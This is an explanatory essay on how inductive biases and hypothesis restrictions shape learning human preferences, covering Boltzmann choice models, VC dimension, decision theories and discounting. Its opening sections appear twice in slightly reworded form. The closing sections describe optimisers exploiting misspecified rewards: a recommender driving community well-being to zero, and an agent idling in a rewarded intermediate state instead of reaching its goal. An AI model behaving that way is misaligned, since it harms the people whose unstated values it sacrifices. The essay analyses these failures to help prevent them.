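# Inductive biases and hypothesis restrictions in learning human preferences

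## What a preference learner has to assume

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from what they do or say, well enough to predict unobserved choices. Robots learn preferences from users' corrections, and recommender systems learn them from clicks. Chatbot companies collect people's judgments on pairs of answers and train a network to predict which answer people will prefer. In each case, the program can learn only some of the preferences a person might have, and it favours some of those over others before it receives any evidence. It needs these assumptions to learn anything beyond the cases it has already seen, but the wrong ones can make it miss the person's actual preference, sometimes no matter how much evidence it gets.

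### From choices to a reward function

A person can give evidence of their preferences by picking the better of two options, demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm off its course or switching the robot off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each of these as a choice from a set. In a comparison, the set holds the two options shown. In a demonstration, it holds every path the person could have taken, although nobody lists them. Pressing the off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on, so it counts as evidence that the person prefers the path that halts to the one the robot was about to finish.

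From such choices the learner infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. The candidate reward functions that it is able to represent make up its hypothesis space. It also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce the choices it observes. Jeon and colleagues use a very common one, Boltzmann rationality:

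P(person chooses c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option in the set, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in chatbot training.

### Why the data never settle the matter

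Each observation rules out some reward functions but usually leaves many. Jeon and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, one comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. Their example is a small grid with a rug and a goal, where the learner has to find how much a person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If both paths in a comparison end at the goal, the person's choice doesn't show how much the goal matters. A demonstration rules out more reward functions because the person chose it over more alternatives.

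*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. Someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values an apple above an orange explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to every other. The second function is useless for predicting what the person will buy next week.

A learner with no bias can only repeat the answers it has been given. The general argument goes back to Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Take a café whose drinks differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as hot or iced, coffee or tea, and sweetened or not, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible drinks. Suppose the learner asks only whether a person likes each drink, and admits every possible pattern of likes and dislikes as a hypothesis. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such patterns, a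 number with 309 digits. After 1,000 answers, 24 drinks remain, and about 16.8 million patterns (2²⁴) still fit the answers. For any one of the remaining drinks, the person likes it in exactly half of those patterns. The learner has covered almost 98% of the menu and can predict the rest no better than chance.

Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition Gordon and desJardins quote in their survey of the subject. The term implies no prejudice or mistake. It is now usually called inductive bias, and it means whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another when the data fit both.

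### Hard restrictions and soft biases

An inductive bias can discourage some hypotheses or, as a hard restriction, exclude them altogether, so that no amount of data can bring them back. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs how energetic they feel for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines in both directions. With enough entries, the fit between the points can be as close as one likes. But however many entries they add, the line beyond the first and last points rises or falls forever, while real energy goes up and down.

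A soft bias makes some hypotheses less likely at the start, but enough data can overrule it. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, uses Bayes' rule to express how this differs from ruling a hypothesis out. Under the rule, a learner's belief in a hypothesis after seeing data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Enough evidence can therefore make a hypothesis with a small prior probable, but one with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

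His running example is fitting a curve to points. One learner can use only straight lines. Another can use any polynomial up to the eighth power of x, but its prior favors progressively smaller coefficients on higher powers. Both favor simple curves, but only the second can learn a complicated one when the data support it.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a large hypothesis space with a soft preference for simple answers does the same work. A soft bias still has a price, which can be read off a standard bound that he sets out. For errors on a scale from zero to one, with probability at least 1 − δ,

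true error ≤ error on the data + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h and n is the number of observations. Halving P(h) adds only log 2 to the top of the fraction, so the guarantee weakens slowly and more data will repair it. At P(h) = 0 the term is infinite for every n, which is the hard restriction again.

### Two parts of a learner's error

However it chooses, a learner's total error splits into two parts:

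total error = (error of the best hypothesis in the space) + (extra error from failing to find that hypothesis)

The first part of the learner's error depends on how closely the best available hypothesis can match the person's actual preferences, and more data does not change it. The second part comes from having a limited sample, and it normally shrinks as observations accumulate. Tightening a hard restriction can never reduce the first part, and will increase it if the best hypothesis is removed. It usually reduces the second part, because fewer wrong hypotheses remain that could fit the sample by chance. A soft bias affects only the second part, because it leaves the set of hypotheses unchanged.

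The bias–variance tradeoff is a close relative of this split. Griffiths derives it by imagining that the learner runs many times, each time on a fresh dataset:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias here is the gap between the truth and the learner's average prediction over all those datasets. Variance is how far its predictions scatter around that average. (This statistical bias depends on what the truth happens to be. An inductive bias belongs to the learner and is the same whatever the truth is.)

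To illustrate bias and variance, Griffiths simulated 100 datasets of ten noisy points each, all from the same quadratic curve, and fitted three kinds of function to them. Straight lines had high bias and fairly low variance. Eighth-degree polynomials had low bias, but their predictions differed wildly from one dataset to the next. Quadratics had low bias and low variance. With 100 points per dataset, the variance of the eighth-degree polynomials fell to about that of the quadratics. A rich hypothesis space is therefore a serious handicap when data are scarce, but much less of one when they are plentiful. The quadratics did best because the true curve was quadratic, and a designer who doesn't know the shape of the true function can't use it to choose a hypothesis space.

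Wilson thinks "trade-off" is the wrong word for the relation between bias and variance, since a flexible learner with a suitable soft bias can have low levels of both. He fitted three regression problems of differing complexity with a second-degree polynomial, a plain fifteenth-degree one, and a fifteenth-degree one with a penalty that grew with each power. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised version matched or beat the others on every problem and at every sample size. That is good evidence against the older habit of choosing the smallest workable hypothesis space, but it comes from fitting curves, where preferring lower powers is a sensible default. The equivalent default for human preferences is much less obvious to me, and the penalty helps only to the extent that the truth tends to be simple in the sense the designer had in mind.

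## What a preference learner has to assume

Preference learning means working out what a person wants from what they do or say, well enough to predict choices that nobody has yet observed. A robot can learn preferences from a user's corrections, and a recommender system can learn them from clicks. Companies that build chatbots collect people's verdicts on pairs of answers and train a network to predict them. In each case the program can consider only some of the preferences a person might have, and it favours some of those over others before it sees any evidence. It needs such assumptions to learn anything beyond the cases it has already seen, but if they are wrong it can miss the person's actual preference, in some cases no matter how much more evidence it gets.

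### From choices to a reward function

A person can give evidence of their preferences by picking the better of two options, demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm off its course or switching the robot off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each of these as a choice from a set. In a comparison, the set contains the two options shown. In a demonstration, it contains every path the person could have taken, although nobody lists them. Pressing the off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue, so it is evidence that the person prefers the path that halts to the one the robot was about to finish.

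From such choices the learner infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. The candidate reward functions that it is able to represent make up its hypothesis space. It also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce the choices it observes. Jeon and colleagues use a very common one, Boltzmann rationality:

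P(person chooses c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option in the set, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when β = 0, and the person almost always picks the best option when β is large. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in chatbot training.

### Why the data never settle the matter

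Each observation rules out some reward functions but usually leaves many. Jeon and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, one comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. In their example, a small grid contains a rug and a goal, and the learner has to find out how much a person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If both paths in a comparison end at the goal, the person's choice doesn't show how much the goal matters to them. A demonstration rules out more reward functions because the person has chosen it over more alternatives.

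*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how different value functions can fit the same behavior. Someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values an apple above an orange explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to any other. The second function fits perfectly but is useless for predicting what the person will buy next week.

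A learner with no bias can only look up answers it has already been given, an argument that goes back to *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980). Suppose a café's drinks differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as hot or iced, coffee or tea, and sweetened or not. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible drinks. The learner asks only whether a person likes each drink, and admits every possible pattern of likes and dislikes as a hypothesis. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such patterns, a number with 309 digits. After 1,000 answers, 24 drinks remain, and about 16.8 million patterns (2²⁴) still fit the answers. For each remaining drink, exactly half of those patterns have the person liking it, so the learner can do no better than chance even after covering almost 98% of the menu.

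Mitchell defined "bias", in a passage quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. It is now usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another when both fit the data. The term does not imply prejudice or error.

### Hard restrictions and soft biases

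An inductive bias can discourage some hypotheses or, as a hard restriction, exclude them so that no data can bring them back. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, gives an example. Someone logs how energetic they feel for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines in both directions. With enough entries, the fit can be as close as one likes within the logged period. Outside it, the line rises or falls forever while real energy goes up and down, and more entries will not fix that.

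A soft bias makes some hypotheses less likely at the start, but enough data can overrule it. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, uses Bayes' rule, which says that a learner's belief in a hypothesis after seeing data is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Evidence can therefore raise a small prior probability but not a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero.

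His running example is fitting a curve to points. One learner may use only straight lines. Another may use any polynomial up to the eighth power of x, but with a prior that favours progressively smaller coefficients on higher powers. Both favour simple curves, but only the second can fit a complicated one when the data support it.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a large hypothesis space with a soft preference for simple answers does the same work. A soft bias still has a price, which shows up in a standard bound that he sets out. For errors on a scale from zero to one, with probability at least 1 − δ,

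true error ≤ error on the data + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h and n is the number of observations. Halving P(h) adds only log 2 to the top of the fraction, so the guarantee weakens slowly and more data will repair it. At P(h) = 0 the term is infinite for every n, which is the hard restriction again.

### Two parts of a learner's error

A learner's total error splits into two parts:

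total error = (error of the best hypothesis in the space) + (extra error from failing to find that hypothesis)

The first part of the error depends on how closely the best available hypothesis can match the person's actual preferences, and more data does not change it. The second part comes from having only a limited sample, and it normally shrinks as observations accumulate. Tightening a hard restriction can never reduce the first part, and will increase it if the restriction excludes the best hypothesis. It usually reduces the second part, because fewer wrong hypotheses remain that could fit the sample by chance. A soft bias affects only the second part, because it leaves the hypothesis space unchanged.

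The bias–variance tradeoff is a close relative of this split. Griffiths derives it by imagining that the learner runs many times, each time on a fresh dataset:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias here is the gap between the truth and the learner's average prediction over all those datasets. Variance is how far its predictions scatter around that average. (This statistical bias depends on what the truth happens to be. An inductive bias belongs to the learner and is the same whatever the truth is.)

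Griffiths illustrated bias and variance by simulating 100 datasets of ten noisy points each, all from one quadratic curve, and fitting three kinds of function. Straight lines gave high bias and fairly low variance. Eighth-degree polynomials gave low bias, but their predictions differed greatly from one dataset to the next. Quadratics did well on both measures. With 100 points per dataset, the choice between quadratics and eighth-degree polynomials made little difference to the variance. A rich hypothesis space is therefore a serious handicap when data are scarce, but much less of one when they are plentiful. The quadratic learner did best because Griffiths had made the true function quadratic, and a designer who doesn't know the form of the true function can't use it to choose a hypothesis space.

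Wilson thinks "trade-off" is the wrong word for the relationship between bias and variance, since a flexible learner with a suitable soft bias can keep both low. He fitted three regression problems of differing complexity with a second-degree polynomial, a plain fifteenth-degree polynomial, and a fifteenth-degree polynomial that penalised higher powers more heavily. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised version matched or beat the others on every problem and at every sample size. This counts against the older habit of choosing the smallest workable hypothesis space. But favouring lower powers is a sensible default for fitting curves, and it is much less obvious what the equivalent default would be for human preferences.

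### Coffee and tea

In the café example, a learner that gives every drink its own score has to find 1,024 numbers. A hard restriction to additive rules reduces this to ten weights, one for each feature, and a drink's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. Anything the learner finds out about "hot" then applies to all 512 hot drinks.

Now suppose a customer prefers hot coffee to iced coffee, and iced tea to hot tea. There is nothing odd about this person. Under an additive rule, though, the two preferences require:

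hot + coffee > iced + coffee, so hot > iced

iced + tea > hot + tea, so iced > hot

The weight for the drink appears on both sides of each line, so it cancels. The other eight features are the same on both sides, so their weights cancel too. This leaves a contradiction, so no set of ten weights can satisfy every line.

The learner's rule then depends on which comparisons it gets. Suppose it uses the Boltzmann model and the customer always chooses hot coffee and iced tea. If half the comparisons concern coffee and half concern tea, the best-fitting rule gives hot and iced equal weight, so it predicts a 50% chance of each even though the customer is perfectly consistent. If nine comparisons in ten concern coffee, the best fit puts the chance of choosing hot at 90% for both drinks, and the learner confidently offers hot tea to a person who never picks it. With more data in the same proportions,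 the learner only estimates that wrong rule more precisely. This is misspecification, where the truth lies outside what the learner's assumptions allow. All the remaining error is in the first part of the split.

An extra weight for the combination "hot and coffee" fixes this. Adding one for every pair of features means 45 more weights, for a total of 55. Allowing combinations of every size brings the total to 1,023, which recovers the full table apart from a constant. A soft version would include the 45 pair weights but start them close to zero, so that the learner behaves almost additively until the data include a customer like this one.

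Early neural networks had the same problem. As Griffiths recounts, Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron could learn only distinctions that can be made with a weighted sum of its inputs, a limit that Minsky and Papert pointed out in 1969. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave a way to train networks with several layers, which do not have this limit. Their method still chose weights by how closely the network fit the training data, but it searched a larger hypothesis space.

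### Where designers set the limits

A preference learner's assumptions are most visible in its choice of features. In the grid with the rug, the learner has features only for the rug, the dirt and the goal. If the person also minded the noise of the robot's wheels, this would still affect their choices, but the learner could only attribute the effect to those three features.

A preference learner also has to assume a form for the reward. Many systems, for example, assume that it is additive, and score a course of action by summing a reward for each moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that such a sum cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the designer includes the earlier promise in the description of every later moment.

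The behavioural model affects which reward function the data appear to support, even when it rules none out. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but people also err systematically, for instance by weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can therefore infer the wrong reward function even when the right one is in its hypothesis space.

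Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may also assume the wrong set of alternatives if nobody observes that set directly. For example, if a guest takes tea because the coffee has run out, a learner that assumes coffee was available will infer a preference for tea.

The last assumptions come from the network itself. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists architecture, weight decay, dropout and the optimisation algorithm among the things that shape what a network learns. The starting weights also matter, especially when they come from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text.

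These influences are mostly soft, and in large networks they may matter more than the outer boundary of the hypothesis space. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) makes that claim about language learning. It responds to Rawski and Heinz, who doubt that the line between hard and soft makes sense, because every learner has a fixed set of computable hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald grant the point but call it trivial, and say the surprise in large networks was how little those outer limits explained. That seems right for large networks, but for a robot with three features or a café with ten weights, the outer limit matters most.

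All these choices assume that there is a preference to find, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to that too. A preference in the technical sense only ranks two options. They argue that people's reasons are richer than that, and that people construct preferences when they need them from ideas such as honesty or beauty, sometimes without success. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find neither better, but not find them equal either. A single number for each option cannot represent this. On their view, treating values as preferences is itself a restriction, which a designer can impose without noticing.

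They do not conclude that the learner should represent everything. A raw list of comparisons between whole possible futures would leave out very little of what a person prefers, but it would be enormous and give almost no guidance on any choice not already on it.

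## How restrictions reduce the data a learner needs

The café learner has ten weights to find if it treats scores as additive, and 1,023 if any combination of features can matter. Learning theory gives estimates of how many more observations the learner needs to find the extra weights, and of how much worse it does if it assumes additivity when the customer's scores are not additive.

### Probably approximately correct learning

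The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A person answers questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner picks a hypothesis based on the answers. The error of that hypothesis is the probability that it mispredicts the person's answer to a new question from the same distribution. A hypothesis space is PAC-learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number of observations n brings the learner's error down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The "approximately" refers to the allowed error ε, while δ allows for the chance that the sample is too unrepresentative to learn from. The same n has to work for every preference in the space and every distribution of questions.

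The required n depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of questions for which the space can fit every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the café learner sees choices between two drinks. Under the additive rule, ten questions can each compare the plainest drink with the same drink plus one feature. Each weight can be positive or negative regardless of the others, so the space can fit all 2¹⁰ patterns of answers. With only ten weights, there is no set of eleven questions for which it can fit every pattern, so the VC dimension is 10.

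If each of the 1,024 drinks has its own score, the learner can fit any answers to the 1,023 questions that compare one drink with each of the others. It can't do this for any set of 1,024 questions, because some of the comparisons must form a loop, and no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The VC dimension is therefore 1,023. For the additive rule with 45 extra pair weights, it is 55.

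When the true preference is in the hypothesis space, the learner needs about

n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

observations, where d is the VC dimension and ≈ leaves out a constant factor. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, trace the history of this bound. Blumer and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version in 1989 for any learner that picks a hypothesis consistent with its data, and Hanneke established in 2016 that the rate above is the best possible. If d is infinite, no n is enough.

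When the truth may lie outside the space, the learner can only hope to do about as well as the best hypothesis it has. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, describe this case with a shopper who follows some simple rule except on a fraction η of occasions. If η is the error of the best hypothesis in the space, the standard guarantee is

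error ≤ η + ε, once n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

More data shrinks ε but not η, which is the first part of the error split in the previous section.

The square on ε also means that the learner needs more data to reach the same precision. If one hypothesis in the space makes no mistakes, the learner can eliminate any other after a single wrong prediction. A hypothesis with error rate ε predicts all n observations correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which quickly approaches zero as n grows. When every hypothesis makes mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates by counting, for example to tell 10% from 11%. As with an opinion poll, halving the margin of error takes four times as much data.

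The table applies both formulas with ε and δ both set to 5%. The second customer always chooses hot coffee and iced tea, and nine in ten comparisons are about coffee.

| Learner's reward function | Customer | VC dimension | Comparisons | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weights | Additive | 10 | 260 | 5% |
| Ten weights | Hot coffee, iced tea | 10 | 5,200 | 15% |
| 55 weights | Hot coffee, iced tea | 55 | 1,160 | 5% |
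| A score for every drink | Either | 1,023 | 20,520 | 5% |

Because the constants are missing, only the proportions are informative. For an additive customer, restricting the learner to ten weights reduces the data it needs by a factor of almost 80. For the other customer, 10 of the 15 percentage points would remain however much data the learner had. Adding 45 weights removes those 10 points and requires only modestly more data.

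### Three theories of choice under uncertainty

Economists face the same choice between small and large hypothesis spaces when they model decisions with unknown outcomes. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) works out the VC dimension of three leading theories. The setting has a finite number of states of the world, one of which will turn out to be true. Each option specifies a payoff for each state, and a person repeatedly chooses between two options.

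Under expected utility, the person gives each state a probability and prefers the option with the higher average payoff. Under Choquet expected utility, the person gives a weight to every set of states, and a set's weight need not equal the sum of its members' weights. For example, the weight on "rain or snow" can be larger than the weight on rain plus the weight on snow. Under max–min expected utility, the person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest average payoff across them.

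The two more flexible theories owe much of their appeal to a thought experiment that Ellsberg published in 1961. In one version, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities can produce both choices:

P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red)

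Yellow cancels here, as the drink's weight did in the café. A max–min chooser who considers every possible mix can still make these choices. The worst-case chance of winning is one-third for red and zero for black. The chance is always two-thirds for "black or yellow", but it can be as low as one-third for "red or yellow". Choquet weights can reproduce the same choices. A learner restricted to expected utility will always have some error on a person like this.

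Basu and Echenique introduce the drawback of flexible theories with a story about a theorist, Alice, who presents experimental support for her theory to a sceptical journal editor, Bob. Bob suspects that Alice chose questions for which any answers would have fitted the theory. He can dismiss this suspicion if the number of questions exceeds the theory's VC dimension, because then at least one possible pattern of answers would have contradicted the theory.

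The VC dimension of expected utility equals the number of states, so Bob needs 11 questions when there are ten states. The VC dimension of Choquet expected utility grows exponentially with the number of states, so he needs more than 250 questions for ten states and more than 180,000 for twenty. Max–min expected utility has a VC dimension of 2 when there are two states, but it is infinite when there are three or more, so no amount of data is enough for him.

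The 250 comes from the 252 ways to pick five states out of ten. For each set of five, Alice could ask whether the subject would rather have a dollar if the true state is in that set, or 50 cents for certain. None of these sets contains another, so a Choquet chooser can give each one a weight above or below a half without affecting the rest, and all 2²⁵² patterns of answers fit the theory.

With two states, the set of probability distributions in the max–min model is an interval, which two numbers describe. With three states, the set can have any number of corners, so it can always be reshaped to fit more answers, and the VC dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique note that limiting the number of corners would make the VC dimension finite again. They interpret their result as an argument that some such restriction is necessary.

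Their figures assume that the person is neutral towards risk. A theory that also had to learn the person's attitude to risk would have a larger VC dimension in all three cases. The figures also assume no further structure on beliefs, and adding some would reduce the VC dimension. Counting parameters cannot replace calculating the VC dimension, since some models with a single parameter have an infinite one.

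### Discounting the future

Some restrictions greatly reduce the data a learner needs, with little loss of fidelity. Chase and Prasad studied people who choose between payment plans spread over T periods. If the learner assumes only that people value money less the longer they wait for it, each period has its own discount, and the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. Under exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the three forms economists use most, the VC dimension grows with the logarithm of T.

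Exponential discounting, which multiplies a payment by the same factor r for each period of delay, shows why. The learner compares two payment plans by the sign of the difference in their discounted values, which is a polynomial in r. With T terms, that sign can change at most T − 1 times as r goes from zero to one. So n questions divide the possible values of r into at most n(T − 1) + 1 intervals, and every value in an interval gives the same answers (apart from exact ties). To fit all 2ⁿ patterns of answers, the learner needs at least 2ⁿ intervals. For daily payments over a year, this is possible only if n is at most 12, so the VC dimension is at most 12, compared with at least 364 for free discounts.

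Exponential discounting doesn't describe people very well. They tend to be more impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow than between day 365 and day 366, which a constant discount factor rules out. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a payment t periods away by 1 + αt, allows for this, and its VC dimension is still logarithmic. A designer who knows the right shape can therefore have a small hypothesis space and a good fit, but that knowledge has to come from studying people, because the bounds only cover how many observations a space requires, not whether it contains the true preferences.

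### Convergence without a finite VC dimension

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives an estimator that works even when the space of preferences has infinite VC dimension. It picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest observed choices, and this estimate converges to the person's true preference as the number of observations grows. The person can make mistakes as long as they choose the option they prefer more than half the time, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the mistakes arise.

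The two papers' results are compatible because convergence and PAC learning are different guarantees. Convergence means that for each true preference some number of observations is enough, but that number may vary by preference. PAC learning requires one number, fixed in advance, that is enough for all of them. For example, a moderate sample may be enough for a max–min chooser whose set of distributions has five corners, while a chooser whose set has 5,000 corners may require a far larger one. Each chooser has a sufficient sample size, but no single size is enough for all possible max–min choosers.

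The convergence theorem guarantees that an analyst's estimate of a person's preferences will eventually approach the truth as the person answers more questions, but it doesn't show how close the estimate is after, say, 1,000 answers. When the space of possible preferences has finite VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues also give a rate of convergence that holds uniformly over the space.

Even this rate can be slow, because it concerns how close the learner gets to the preference itself, and two rather different preferences may agree on most questions. For expected utility over lotteries with three prizes, and a person whose error rate stays below some fixed level under one half, the upper bound on the data needed grows with the sixteenth power of the precision. Halving the permitted distance from the true preference therefore multiplies the bound by 65,536, though the estimator may need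 much less data than the bound allows.

A learner also needs a separate restriction to converge on the person's true preference. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1 and is never asked about 0 itself. One hypothesis matches this person's preference except below a turning point near 0, where smaller numbers rank higher and 0 ties with 1 for best. If the turning point is close enough to 0, the hypothesis fits every answer so far. As answers accumulate, the learner can keep moving the turning point closer to 0, and it ends up with a preference that wrongly puts 0 at the top.

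To prevent this, they require that the space contain the limit of any converging sequence of its members, and that no preference in it have a broad region of indifference. In ordinary consumer choice, both conditions hold if people want more of every good and their preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity. Their follow-up, *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023), uses a similar assumption, that people prefer an option that pays more in every state, to recover utilities in a setting that includes both Choquet and max–min choosers. These weak assumptions make convergence possible, but they don't make it fast.

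### Learning from purchases

A purchase gives the learner more information than a single comparison, because the buyer chose it over everything else the same money could have bought, but the learner still needs restrictions. Economists commonly assume that people want more of every good and value each extra unit less. Beigman and Vohra showed in 2006 that with these assumptions alone, no finite number of purchases lets a learner predict the next ones reliably. An older theorem of Afriat's helps explain why. If any increasing utility function explains a finite list of purchases, then so does one with diminishing returns, so assuming diminishing returns doesn't rule out any list of purchases that an increasing utility function could explain.

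Zadimoghaddam and Roth, in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012, revised 2018), therefore restricted the hypothesis space to linear valuations, in which each good has a fixed value per unit. Such a buyer starts with the good that offers the most value per dollar, then buys the next best, and so on until the money runs out. If coffee costs $12 a bag and tea $8, and someone buys all the coffee on offer and no tea, a bag of coffee must be worth at least 1.5 times as much to them as a bag of tea. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower limit on this ratio for every pair of goods and tightens them with each purchase. To predict purchases with error ε, it needs roughly g²/ε observations for g goods, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

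The square comes from tracking every pair separately. Balcan and colleagues removed it by treating the whole purchase as one prediction from g weights, which reduced the requirement to roughly g/ε. They also proved that no method can do much better. For 100 goods and a 5% error, this reduces the number of purchases needed from about 200,000 to about 2,000, again ignoring constant factors.

Their results for other kinds of buyer show how the amount of data needed depends on the restriction. If a person wants goods only in fixed proportions, such as two sugars with every coffee, a single purchase reveals the proportions. If the value of each good falls in up to κ steps, and the learner knows where the steps come, it needs about κ times as much data as in the linear case. With any number of steps, this space still adds up a separate value for each good, so it excludes buyers whose value for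 one good depends on how much they have of another. Beigman and Vohra's negative result is for a wider space that includes such buyers.

### Limits of the bounds

PAC bounds hold for every preference in the space and every distribution of questions, including the hardest cases, so a learner in practice may need far fewer observations. Basu and Echenique point out that an analyst who knows or controls how the questions arise can avoid their negative result for max–min.

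The bounds also explain large neural networks poorly. A big enough network can fit almost any pattern of answers to its training questions, including random ones. Its VC dimension is then larger than the number of observations, and the formulas give an ε above 1, which guarantees nothing. Yet such networks often predict new answers well. VC dimension depends only on which hypotheses a space contains, so it reflects hard restrictions but not a learner's soft bias towards some hypotheses over others. The bound from Wilson in the previous section accounts for soft biases better because it uses the prior probability of each hypothesis.

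The guarantee covers only average error on the training distribution, which is a more serious limit for preference learning. A learner with a 10% error rate can make occasional mistakes on every topic or get every question about tea wrong. The guarantee also stops holding when the questions come from a different distribution. This is bound to happen when a system uses the learned reward function to decide what to do, since it searches for the options with the highest scores, and those may be unlike anything in the data.

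### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a reward function omits attributes that people value. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a reward function that includes only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

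If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its reward function, and get a higher score.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 2, 4, 4 and 8, for a total of 18, and its reward function covers only revenue and quality. At first, moving resources out of well-being raises the total. With diversity at 4, well-being at 5 and the other two at about 5.4 each, the total is 19.9, close to the maximum of 20. But the system can still raise its own score, so it continues until revenue and quality are both at 7.1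 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, well below the initial 18.

In that example the damage stops when the omitted attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the damage has no limit, so optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

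A case with two attributes shows what each condition does. Let revenue a and well-being b add up to at most 4, let the reward function mention only revenue, and let the true value be −(2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ), so that each attribute matters less the more of it there is:

| Revenue | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 8 | −4 | −16 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,024 |

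If well-being could not fall below zero, the loss would stop at −1.06. If the true value were a + b, it would be 4 in every row, and the omission would do no harm. The unlimited loss depends on diminishing returns and on an attribute that can fall very low. Most things people value seem to have diminishing returns, but the second condition is harder to judge in general.

A PAC guarantee can hold despite this problem. If well-being hardly varied among the options in the training data, a learner without a feature for it would still predict people's choices almost perfectly, and η would be close to zero. The system that optimises the learned reward function then changes well-being a great deal, so the earlier accuracy is no longer relevant.

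A reward function can also lead to bad behavior without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has an example in which an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The learned reward function is slightly wrong because it also rewards an intermediate state on the way to the goal. If the agent earns M/20 for every time step it stays in that state, waiting there forever gives a higher average reward than reaching the goal, so the agent never does what the person wanted.

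Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the robot optimises one fixed reward function indefinitely, and they prove that two changes to this setup can help. First, if the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in its reward is also a gain for the person. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Second, the person can revise the reward function at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

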